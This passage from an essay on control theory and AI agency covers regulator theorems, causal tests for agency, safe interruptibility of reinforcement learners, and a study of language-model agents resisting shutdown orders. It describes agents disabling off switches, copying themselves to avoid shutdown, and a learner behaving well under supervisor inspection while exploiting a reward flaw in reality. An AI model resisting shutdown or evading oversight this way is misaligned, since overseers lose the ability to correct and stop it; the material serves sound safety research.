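Powers did not extend the claim to machines. He said that engineers draw the reference as an external input because people are meant to operate artificial control systems, and his gun has a knob for that purpose. Whether an AI system is more like the gun or the experimental subject depends on how its developers built and trained it.

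The most important feature of a language-model agent is what determines its target. The agent usually receives its operator's instructions as text, along with web pages, error messages and everything else it reads. In Powers's terms, this text is sensory input. The agent acts on the instructions because training has disposed it to, just as the subject keeps the cursor on the mark because he is willing to. If training has also given the agent a target of its own, it may follow instructions only where they serve that target, so a system prompt may not work as a dial even if it looks like one to the person writing it. The investment experiments of Menon and colleagues suggest that models differ in this, since not all of them adopted the new goal when their system prompts changed.

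It also matters whether the agent's actions can affect its instructions, and whether it can check where an instruction came from. If an agent took its target from any text it read, its operator could easily correct it, but a stranger could redirect it just as easily.

Powers's own method, which Richard Marken calls "the test for the controlled variable" in the foreword to the book, is to disturb a quantity and see whether the system opposes the change. An experimenter could apply it to the instruction by changing the task it gives the agent and watching both the instruction and the result. If the result follows the new instruction and the agent leaves the instruction alone, the instruction is working as a dial, at least for changes of that kind. If the agent restores the old wording, or leaves the new wording in place but still produces the old result, something else is setting its target.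 The agent would need permission to edit the instruction during the test, because otherwise the new wording would stay in place whether or not the agent would have restored the old one.

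## Does resisting a person require a model of the person?

A thermostat reheats a room the same way whether the wind or a person opened the window. It therefore resists the person in a small way, without containing anything that corresponds to her. A well-known theorem seems to rule this out. According to its title, every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A person who interferes is part of what the regulator has to deal with, so if the title is right, a machine can resist people well only if it has an internal model of them, meaning a structure that corresponds to them.

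### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, considered a regulator that gives a response *R* to the state *S* of a system. The response and the state together determine an outcome *Z*. They called regulation successful when the entropy of *Z* is as low as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is. For outcomes with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is the sum of the terms *p* log₂(1/*p*). It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all are equally likely.

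Suppose an unheated house would be at 14, 17 or 20 degrees, each on a third of nights, and its heater can add 0, 3 or 6 degrees. One regulator adds 6 on 14-degree nights, 0 on 20-degree nights, and either 3 or 6 with equal probability on 17-degree nights. The house then ends up at 20 degrees on five nights in six and at 23 on one in six, so the entropy of its temperature is about 0.65 bits. A regulator that always adds 3 on 17-degree nights instead keeps the house at 20 every night, which reduces the entropy to zero.

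The theorem states that the simplest of the regulators that minimise the entropy of the outcome is a function of the system's state, *R* = *h*(*S*), where *h* assigns one response to each state. "Simplest" here means that the regulator makes no unnecessary random choices.

To prove this, Conant and Ashby imagined a regulator that sometimes meets the same state with responses that lead to different outcomes, as the coin-tosser does. Over all nights, one of these outcomes is at least as likely as the other. If the regulator always chose the response that leads to the likelier outcome in that state, the two probabilities would become more unequal while their sum stayed the same, which always lowers entropy. The original regulator therefore did not minimise entropy. An optimal regulator can still choose at random between responses to the same state, but only if they all lead to the same outcome.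 Removing these unnecessary choices leaves one response for each state.

The proof assumes that the states have fixed probabilities and that the response and the state determine the outcome exactly. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later dropped the second assumption, letting chance also affect the outcome. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models of their systems, but only because those regulators are more complicated than necessary.

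### Why critics reject the title

A rule that assigns a response to each state can assign the same response to all of them. Suppose someone wants a bedroom to be equally dark every morning. A blackout blind that stays down achieves this in any weather, so "always down" is an optimal rule and a constant function of the weather. But nobody could learn anything about the weather by looking at the blind. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, and Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, both object that the theorem would count such a rule as a model. Richens and colleagues conclude that the theorem shows only that the regulator behaves deterministically.

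The word "good" is also misleading because low entropy only means that the outcome is predictable. Harwood repeats the example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350 degrees Fahrenheit and would count as good by this standard, even though nobody could live in the room.

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, called Conant and Ashby's opening "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), he points out that their proof gives the regulator direct access to the system's state, although their explanation has the regulator respond to the disturbance. A regulator that copied the state to its output would then qualify as a model. We normally expect a model to do more, such as infer unobserved facts from the available evidence.

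These objections matter when a person interferes with the heater. If the relevant state is whether the window is open, the theorem implies at most that the heater's response depends on the window. The heater can meet that condition by turning up when the window is open, without modelling the person who opened it.

Wentworth also found conditions under which an optimal regulator does have to contain a model. In his version, the regulator first sees some evidence, stores part of it, and discards the rest. It then learns which task it faces and has to choose the best response using only the task and what it stored. Storage uses resources, so the regulator keeps no more than it needs.

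Suppose an office robot reads a week of messages and then has to take a parcel to the manager on Friday, when she will be either at her office or at home. One set of messages would make it 70 per cent likely that she will be at the office, and another would make it 80 per cent likely. If a wasted trip to the office is as bad as a wasted trip to her home, the robot should go to the office in both cases, so it needn't remember which messages it read. But if a wasted trip to the office is three times as bad, it should go there only when the probability that she is there is above 75 per cent. A robot that might face the second kind of errand therefore has to remember which of the two probabilities applies.

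Wentworth's condition is that any two different sets of probabilities have different best responses in at least one possible task. He proved that, under this condition, what an optimal regulator stores must correspond exactly to the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the evidence. This is a model in a substantial sense, and in the example it models where the manager will be.

The robot stores this because its errands depend on the manager. If they depended only on the weather, then by the same argument it would store nothing about her. Wentworth's result also assumes perfect decisions and the least possible storage, so it is only an approximate guide to real machines. It suggests that a system will model people if it has to prepare for many different tasks whose success depends on those people.

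### Copying the source of a disturbance

Control engineers have a more precise result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. It applies to a controller that must reduce the error to zero over time for a whole class of disturbances, even if the machinery differs slightly from its design. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) summarises the principle as saying that such a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances. The classical proof covers linear systems whose properties stay fixed, and Ruffini notes that no equally complete version exists for non-linear ones.

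The difference between the two results is easiest to see in a small example. Let the room's temperature be

*y* = *u* + *d*,

where *u* is the temperature the heater would produce if nobody interfered and *d* is a push from outside. The target is 20. At each step, the controller changes *u* by half of the error, which is 20 − *y*. Engineers call this an integrator because *u* keeps a running total of past corrections.

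The table starts with *u* = 20 and shows the room's temperature under three kinds of push. The first is a constant −4, the second starts at zero and grows by one degree of cooling at each step, and the third alternates between +4 and −4.

| Step | Constant push | Growing push | Alternating push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| 1 | 18 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 | 19 | 18.5 | 25 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 18.25 | 14.5 |
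| 4 | 19.75 | 18.125 | 25.25 |
| In the long run | 20 | 18 | 14.67 and 25.33 in turn |

The controller completely cancels the constant push without any information about who or what is pushing. It does store the size of the push, since it ends up with *u* = 24. When the error is zero, *u* stays constant, as the push does, and this constancy is the controller's copy of the source in the sense of the internal model principle.

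Against the growing push, the error settles at 2 degrees. The controller then raises *u* by half of that, or 1 degree, at each step, which offsets the growth of the push but doesn't reduce the error. To remove the error, the controller needs a second integrator, a running total *v* that grows by one-sixteenth of the error at each step and that the controller adds to its usual correction. If we switch this on when the room has settled at 18, the error falls to about 0.5 after ten steps and 0.05 after twenty. By then *v* is close to 1, the rate at which the push grows.

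The original controller does worse under the alternating push. With no controller, the room would swing between 16 and 24. The controller makes these swings larger because its corrections arrive one step late, after the push has reversed. A different controller could add half the error to its correction, then reverse the correction's sign for the next step. Under the same push, it would produce temperatures of 24, 18, 21, 19.5 and 20.25, and the error would continue to halve. But under a constant push of −4, the room would settle at 14.67 with this controller, which is colder than with no controller.

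Each of these controllers has a model of a pattern but not of a person. A fan on a timer could produce the same alternating push as someone opening and closing a window. Unlike the fan, the person can notice which pattern the controller handles and switch to another.

### What newer theorems prove

Newer results use "model" in several senses. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even "world model" can mean a predictor of what happens next, a video generator or a learned simulator, and that such a model need not capture every aspect of the surroundings. For each theorem, we therefore have to ask what sort of model it establishes and whether that model has to include the people who interfere.

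Virgo and colleagues proved that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings that change consistently with what it senses. Suppose a room warms from 20 to 21 degrees during each minute the boiler is on, and cools back to 20 during each minute it is off. The thermostat turns the boiler on at 20 and off at 21. An observer can treat "on" as the belief that the room is at 20 and "off" as the belief that it is at 21. These beliefs are always correct, and the sensor updates them at the right time.

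In general, the observer starts with the set of combined states from which the regulator and its surroundings stay within the goal. For each state of the regulator, the observer attributes to it the belief that the surroundings are in one of the states paired with that state in the set. The proof covers only deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, but it doesn't require the regulator to observe everything.

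The result even applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief it supposedly has can never change. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call such models trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. Suppose a child pushes against a door that a doorstop is holding open. An observer may count the child as part of the surroundings that the doorstop has beliefs about, but the doorstop stays in the same state whatever the child does. So under the theorem, every system that resists a person has some model of her, but the model may contain no information.

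Ruffini uses a measure that doesn't depend on interpretation. He treats the world and the regulator as computer programs, and measures the complexity of a record by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The temperature record of a room that stays at 20 degrees all year is simpler than that of a room whose temperature drifts with the weather. Let Δ be the number of bits by which the regulator simplifies the record. The regulator contains a model of the world, in Ruffini's sense, if knowing the regulator shortens the shortest description of the world. Let *M* be the number of bits this saves.

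Ruffini assumes that shorter programs are more probable in advance, with each extra bit halving the probability. He then proves that once someone has seen the record, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator is at most

*C* × 2^(*M* − Δ),

where *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on the pair. If the regulator saves 20 bits but shares only 5 with the world, the bound is *C* × 2⁻¹⁵, or *C* divided by about 33,000. A regulator that greatly simplifies the record is therefore unlikely to share little with the world.

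The bound applies to only one pair at a time, and many improbable pairs can add up to something probable. No program can compute these shortest descriptions in general, so anyone applying the theorem has to estimate them with compression software. Even if the regulator and the world share a lot of information, it may all concern the insulation of the house rather than the habits of the person who opens the window.

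The theorem of Richens and colleagues bears most directly on AI agents. They consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each made up of a sequence of sub-goals. The agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent on every goal of up to *n* sub-goals. They prove that someone who knows only how the agent chooses its actions can work out how its environment behaves. If an action really leads to some result with probability *P*, the estimate is wrong by at most

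√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose an operator answers 30 per cent of the agent's messages. The agent's goal is either to press key A and then receive at most *k* replies to its next 100 messages, or to press key B and then receive more than *k*. The best choice is B when *k* is below 30 and A when *k* is 30 or more. By varying *k* and noting where the agent switches, we learn, without the agent telling us, that the operator answers about 30 per cent of messages.

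For a perfect agent and goals of up to 101 sub-goals, the formula gives a maximum error of about 0.065. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible one, the maximum rises to about 0.092. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents trained in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average.

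If an agent only has to get the next step right, observing its choices doesn't usefully narrow down the probabilities. It may need to encode which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. A thermostat that responds only to the present temperature is closer to this kind of agent than to one that can carry out a hundred sub-goals in order.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see everything around them, provided δ is below one half. Cifuentes also showed that, for agents that don't choose at random, much simpler goals with only two alternatives each are enough. Strangely, even an agent that can't tell any states apart must encode how they lead to one another. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states, so the agent has to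 know the probabilities to choose the better alternative, though it can then move at random. The result might no longer hold if slow success counted for less.

Two of the remaining assumptions limit what these theorems can show about resistance to people. One is that the probabilities never change. An operator who learns from what the agent does will break this assumption, unless her memory counts as part of the environment's state. The other is that the agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. The agent cannot leave a permanent shutdown, so the theorems don't cover environments where one can happen.

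Within these limits, the theorems support the claim that if an agent is good at long tasks involving people, it must encode how those people usually respond. Richens and colleagues say their theorem does not show whether an agent uses this information for planning, so the theorem can't show that an agent uses it to resist anyone.

### Opponents who adapt and acts not yet taken

An agent can overcome a fixed obstacle, such as a locked folder, by trying other routes until one works. If the folder is locked only from midnight to six, a record of the times is enough. The agent doesn't need to represent a person in either case, even if a person set the lock.

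An opponent who adapts is harder to resist. Suppose the original controller, with one integrator and a target of 20, faces a woman who wants the room at 16 and can see the heater's output. At each step she cools the room just enough to bring it down to 16. The controller measures an error of 4 and raises *u* by 2, and she adds 2 degrees of cooling. A second integrator would make *u* rise faster, but she would still match it. No model of a fixed pattern helps, because she chooses how much to cool the room in response to what the controller has just done.

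The controller could still win if it had more power. If she can supply at most 10 degrees of cooling, she reaches her limit when *u* is 26. After that the room warms to 18, 19 and 19.5, and the controller has beaten an adaptive opponent without any model of her. Blind trial and error can also succeed, but it takes an enormous number of failures. Bacteria, for example, evolve resistance to one antibiotic after another, although they contain no model of the doctors who prescribe them.

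A system that can't risk a contest of strength or repeated failure needs some way to predict what its opponent will do. It may not need a model of that particular person. A chess program chooses its moves as if its opponent will make the strongest reply the program can find, and this works against almost anyone. The controller could do well by recording when the woman is out and heating the room then. To find a way around her that nobody had tried, it would need to represent more, such as what she can see, what she wants and what might change her mind.

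To resist a shutdown, a system has to act on some earlier sign. Conant and Ashby describe how a cow does this with cold. If its blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But when experimenters blow ice-cold air past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because the skin has already detected the cold. Conant and Ashby considered this kind of regulation superior because a regulator that responds only to errors can never remove all variation.

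The cow must connect cold skin with a later loss of heat, but it doesn't need to know where the cold air comes from. Similarly, if an administrator always logs in a minute before she shuts an agent down, training could produce an agent that copies itself to another computer whenever she logs in. This agent would model the link between the login and the shutdown, and little else about her. If she used a different account or cut the power at the wall, the habit would fail. An agent that could foresee kinds of shutdown it had never met would need to represent her reasons for wanting one and her means of carrying it out.

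Language models learn from vast amounts of text by and about people, so agents built on them probably already have some of this information. It could help an agent prevent a shutdown, or equally help it recognise that its operator wants it to stop.

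## Human interference as a causal intervention

A persistence test pushes a system off course and checks whether it gets back to its goal. Another kind of test changes the effects of the system's actions, lets the system learn of the change, and checks whether it then acts differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds on this second kind of test by defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

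### Graphs, interventions and mechanisms

To make the definition exact, they used causal graphs. Such a graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. In the graph for the house whose boiler has its sensor on the outside wall, the outside temperature has an arrow to the boiler's output, and both have arrows to the room's temperature. If the boiler is working hard, we can infer that it is cold outside.

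An intervention sets a variable from outside the system and cuts it off from its usual causes. If a repairman jams the boiler at full power, the outside temperature stops affecting the boiler. The boiler still warms the room, but we can no longer infer anything about the weather from how hard it is running.

The arrows show which variables affect which, but not how. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair every variable with a mechanism variable, which specifies how the original variable depends on its causes. Jamming the boiler for one night sets its output without changing its mechanism. Fitting a new controller changes the mechanism, and so changes how the boiler responds on every later night. When a variable is an agent's choice, its mechanism variable is the agent's policy.

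Causal models usually assume that mechanisms are independent, so that changing one leaves the others unchanged. For example, countries differ in how much high ground they have, but altitude affects air temperature in the same way in all of them. An agent's policy is an exception, because it can change when another mechanism changes.

### A mouse on ice

In the main example from *Discovering Agents*, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row and sets off to the left or the right. The floor is icy, so with probability *p* = 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. The causal graph has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese.

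If the mouse sets off to the right, it gets the cheese with probability

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7,

and if it sets off to the left, with probability 0.3. The table shows what happens when an experimenter changes the ice or the usual place of the cheese.

| *p* (ends up where it chose) | *q* (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese, going right | Chance of cheese, going left |
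|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | **0.7** | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | **0.7** |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | **0.7** |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | **0.7** | 0.3 |

In the third row, the ice is so slippery that the mouse does best to aim left and slide right. The experimenter keeps each change in place over many trials so the mouse can learn about it. If the mouse's policy changes with *p* and with *q*, the experimenter draws two arrows to the policy, one from the mechanism of the mouse's position and one from the mechanism that determines whether it gets the cheese.

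Two more checks show what the mouse is after. In the first, the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that wants only cheese will then stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was a means to the cheese. In the second, the experimenter carries the mouse to a random square, regardless of what it chooses. Since its choice can no longer affect whether it gets the cheese, the mouse should stop responding to where the cheese is. If it responded to the cheese's location before this change and ignores it afterwards, its choice counts as a decision and the cheese as its goal.

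Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the right decisions and goals under certain assumptions, some of them strong. For instance, every agent must choose optimally in every situation and never change its policy without something to gain. When a person and a robot share a goal, the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent, so it can't show that one is correcting the other.

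### Adapting a policy and restoring an outcome

An agent in this sense need not be persistent. A mouse that sets off to the right, slips to the left and finds no cheese cannot try again if it has only one move. It is still an agent if it would have set off to the left had the cheese usually been on that side.

A thermostat is persistent but is not an agent. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder. Ashby's homeostat comes closer to qualifying as an agent. When he reversed a connection by hand, he changed how the machine's currents affected its magnets, and the selectors stepped until they reached settings that worked again. But if he had disconnected the currents from the magnets and held one magnet past its limit, that magnet's selector would have kept stepping even though no setting could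 help. The mouse that the experimenter carries about, by contrast, should stop adjusting its choices because they no longer affect where it goes.

Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat and its designers together do form an agent, since designers who knew about the altered heater would have built a different thermostat. Similarly, a policy learned by reinforcement learning usually stays fixed after training, so the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally is not. This resembles Wright's view that a goal depends on why the behaviour occurs.

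Language-model agents are harder to classify. Their weights don't normally change while they work, but an agent that reads that a copying command now deletes files will probably stop using it. We can describe this as a fixed policy responding to one more input, or as a policy adapting because the agent learned of the change from the message. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) raise the related objection that one can draw the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them.

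"Measuring Goal-Directedness" proposes a score instead of a yes-or-no test. The score measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. Since a system may pursue a goal well or badly, the method finds the most random policy that achieves each level of success, then uses whichever of these policies predicts the system best.

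For example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives moving towards the cheese a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to what the mouse does is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

A random guess gets ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. So does a mouse that always runs away from it, because the cheese predicts its behaviour just as well.

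The score depends on the conditions in which someone observes the system. If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that turns right out of habit scores 0.69 too, so the observer has to move the cheese to expose the habit. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that measuring the score under interventions may solve it. They also prove that a system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect. An agent with no influence over its off switch therefore scores zero for staying on, even if staying on would be useful to it.

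### What a person can set

People can try to stop or redirect a system by setting different variables. In the table, an operator interferes with a robot delivering a parcel.

| What the operator sets | Example | Can the robot respond afterwards? | Could it have adapted beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | Puts a crate in the corridor | Yes, if it detects the crate | Yes, by choosing another corridor |
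| A single action | Turns it back by remote control | Not during that action, but perhaps at the next | Yes, by avoiding places where the remote control works |
| The policy | Installs a new control program | Only as the new program directs | Yes, while the old program was running |
| The objective | Changes the address | Yes, if its policy depends on the address | Yes, if it foresaw the change and planned by the old address |

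When a person places a crate in the corridor, the state of the corridor no longer depends on its usual causes, but the robot's senses and movements are still connected to its policy. The robot can treat the crate like any other obstacle. Persistence tests mostly use this kind of interference.

When the operator takes over the steering, this breaks the causal link between the robot's choice and its movement. Kenton and colleagues represent this case with separate nodes for the choice and the resulting action. The robot may go on choosing "forward" while it rolls backwards. It can turn round again as soon as the operator lets go, so a brief override may cause only a delay.

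Installing a new control program replaces the rule the robot would have used to respond to the change. Shutting the robot down also replaces that rule, with a policy of doing nothing. The old program can therefore resist only in advance, perhaps by locking the port through which the operator installs software. But if engineers edit a policy and then resume training it on the old reward, training may undo the edit. In that case, the larger system that includes training could respond to the edit, even though the finished robot could not.

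Changing the objective has different effects in different systems. A robot that looks up its destination's address before each move will head for the new one, while a robot with a fixed route won't change course. If the objective was a reward that engineers used in training, changing it has no effect until they retrain the robot. A robot that uses its current objective to plan ahead might try to prevent the change. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes ways to prevent this by designing rewards so that an agent moves from one reward function to another as if it had not anticipated the change.

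Designers can also misjudge what an objective depends on. One proposal was to reward recommender systems for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that they would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the model learned from the clicks of past users, its predictions depend on how recommendations change people. The system's policy will then adapt to how recommendations change people too.

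Timing matters in all four cases. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions that an agent knows about when it settles on a policy from later ones it does not know about. The operator's use of the remote control might be unexpected, or the robot might have learned its whole policy while the remote control was in use.

### Learners whose actions people override

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied learners that people interrupt during training. If a learner expects reward from whatever the interruption prevents, it may learn to disable the stop button. They looked for learners that would learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates their formal condition, which is that the policy learned under continuing interruptions must, in the long run,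 be the best policy for a world in which the interruptions have stopped.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, proved that Q-learning, a common algorithm, is already safely interruptible, meaning that interruptions do not stop it from eventually learning the policy that would be optimal without them. They also proved that Sarsa needs only an easy modification to meet this condition. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the result for Q-learning to any rule for overriding actions, including rules that inspect the learner's policy.

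Suppose the delivery robot gets a reward of 10 if it makes it through a corridor. On half of its trips, the operator makes it turn back there, and it gets nothing. It can also break its remote-control receiver before it enters, which reduces its reward by 2 and leaves it with 8 every time.

A Q-learning robot keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each place. After every step, it adjusts the estimate for the action it carried out, using the reward and the value of the best action available next. In the corridor the best action is "forward", worth 10. When the operator turns the robot back, it adjusts its estimate for "turn back" and leaves "forward" at 10. It therefore values entering the corridor at 10, prefers that to 8, and never learns to break the receiver, although it earns only 5 on average. (The operator must let it through sometimes, or it would never discover that going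 forward earns 10.)

Sarsa uses the value of the next action instead of the best one. When people override the robot's actions, the next action can be the one the robot carries out, as in what Langlois and Everitt call "empirical Sarsa", or one drawn from the robot's own policy, as in "virtual Sarsa". They also tested evolution strategies, which compare whole policies by the total reward each one earns.

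| Algorithm | Value of entering the corridor | Value of breaking the receiver first | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | 8 | Enters, and often has to turn back |
| Virtual Sarsa | 10 | 8 | Enters, and often has to turn back |
| Empirical Sarsa | 5 | 8 | Breaks the receiver |
| Evolution strategies | 5 | 8 | Breaks the receiver |

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of small test environments, had instead attributed the safety of Q-learning to its being "off-policy", meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it learns about the policy it is following and still ignores overrides. Safety depends on whether the value the algorithm computes includes overrides.

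An engineer can change this without replacing the algorithm. If the Q-learning robot records the command it gave instead of the movement it made, it attributes the results of the trips on which the operator turned it back to "forward". Its estimate for "forward" then falls to 5, and it learns to break the receiver. Langlois and Everitt make the same point about their experiments, in which recording the original action would turn the override into an ordinary feature of the environment.

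Langlois and Everitt's experiments agreed with the theory. In an off-switch environment, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. Virtual Sarsa became somewhat more likely to disable the switch late in training, which they attributed to unstable learning.

Ignoring overrides has a drawback. In another environment, an agent could earn a small reward by drinking whisky, but many of its moves were then random. The algorithms treated these random moves as the same kind of event as an operator's override, so the two that left the off switch alone drank the whisky and the other two avoided it.

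A third experiment used a supervisor who inspected the agent's policy. The agent chose between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, but one time in ten it ended up in the other. Completing the task earned a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the agent reached the real task, the supervisor first ran its policy in simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor made the agent abort, with a penalty of 3.

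| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

The averages follow from the rewards and the one-in-ten chance of a switch. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Empirical Sarsa avoided the place where it expected the supervisor to intervene, but it did not behave differently in simulation to prevent the intervention, because it accounts for overrides only at later steps. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well in simulation and so avoided the override in reality. An honest agent would have averaged 1.8. Langlois and Everitt thought the agents with the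 lowest average rewards were arguably the best to have, because they made the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

### Being an agent does not settle the matter

All four algorithms would pass the test for agents with respect to the parcel, because their policies would change if the reward moved to another corridor and training continued. They differ in whether the policy also depends on how often the operator overrides it. Kenton and colleagues draw an arrow from the override's mechanism to the policy because they assume that agents are optimal, and ignoring overrides usually reduces reward. Q-learning has no such arrow, so a system can adapt to almost everything that affects its goal without adapting to how often a person interrupts it.

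One can test for the arrow directly by changing how often the operator intervenes, letting the system learn about the change, and seeing whether its behaviour changes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea to define intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would serve the agent just as well, provided that action were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, a coffee-fetching robot resists being switched off. If it were certain to stay on anyway, it could fetch the coffee without resisting, so it intends to stay on.

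The same test applies to a delivery robot that breaks its receiver. Suppose the operator promises never to use the remote control again, and the robot has good reason to believe the promise. If the robot then stops breaking the receiver, it had been doing so to avoid being turned back. If it continues, perhaps because its shortest route runs over the cable, the damage was a side effect.

The proofs about Q-learning and Sarsa concern simple learners that keep a table of values and repeatedly try every action in every state, so they don't show what a large neural network will learn. *AI Safety Gridworlds* says that policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models, are like Sarsa in not being safely interruptible without changes. But no algorithm can learn from overrides if nobody overrides the system during training.

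A robot that plans can take the operator into account even if it has never been overridden, because it may learn from its manual that the operator can turn it back in the corridor. If it includes this in its predictions and maximizes only its expected reward, it will compare 5 for driving into the corridor with 8 for breaking the receiver, and it will break the receiver on its first trip. If its planning leaves out the operator, as an ordinary chess program leaves out the power supply, it will compare 10 with 8 and drive into the corridor.

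## How current AI agents respond to an order to stop

Agents built on language models could plan around an order to stop, but current ones usually don't. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports 63,000 tests in which an agent received a shutdown request partway through a task. The agents postponed the shutdown, refused it or tried to carry on in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of work.

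An agent might fail to stop because it treats the order like a fault to work around, because it has conflicting instructions, or because it doubts that the order is genuine.

### Interrupting recorded work

Biyani and colleagues took records of agents at work, cut each record off at some point, inserted a shutdown request and asked a model to respond. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown or refuse it. It could also first ask to have the request's digital signature checked, to confirm that the request came from the trusted operator. The software blocked any further work on the task, so the tests show what each model attempted but not whether it could have succeeded.

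The records came from 50 tasks in each of three collections: SWE-bench (real software problems), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (developers' own sessions with coding agents). The request came in six versions: a plain instruction to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a need to free computing resources because of a failure elsewhere, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task, and a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget. With seven models and ten points in each record, there were 7 × 150 × 6 × 10 = 63,000 tests. The table gives the percentage of responses that did not comply.

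| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All seven | 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

The wording of the request also affected compliance. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply 27.5 per cent of the time when told of a failure elsewhere, but only 2.3 per cent of the time when told the task had been cancelled.

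These results count against the strongest version of Soares's argument, in which a system that can get past any kind of obstacle treats its operators as another obstacle. Coding agents routinely work around errors and missing files, yet most of these models stopped almost every time. Resistance also did not simply rise with ability. In a side test, Biyani and colleagues gave 19 models a plain instruction to stop, without a signature check, on 50 SWE-bench tasks. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model, failed to stop on 78 per cent of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 on 44 per cent, while seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, always stopped.

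The tests cover only what an agent does after it receives the order, so an agent that talked its operator out of giving the order would score as fully compliant. They also cover only goals given in the agent's instructions. An agent that had acquired a goal in training might resist more.

Agents might also behave better because they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to rate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The SWE-chat transcripts averaged 0.79, about the same as a reference set of transcripts from real use (0.81), while the two benchmarks averaged 0.95 and 0.98. Non-compliance was no higher on SWE-chat than on Terminal-Bench, so there is no sign that agents resist much more when the setting looks real. This evidence is weak, because the collections also differed in their tasks and scoring, and the judges'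 ratings don't show what the agents themselves recognised.

### The reasons agents gave

Another model labelled each non-compliant response with a reason. The table shows the main reasons as percentages of the labelled responses.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request looks suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
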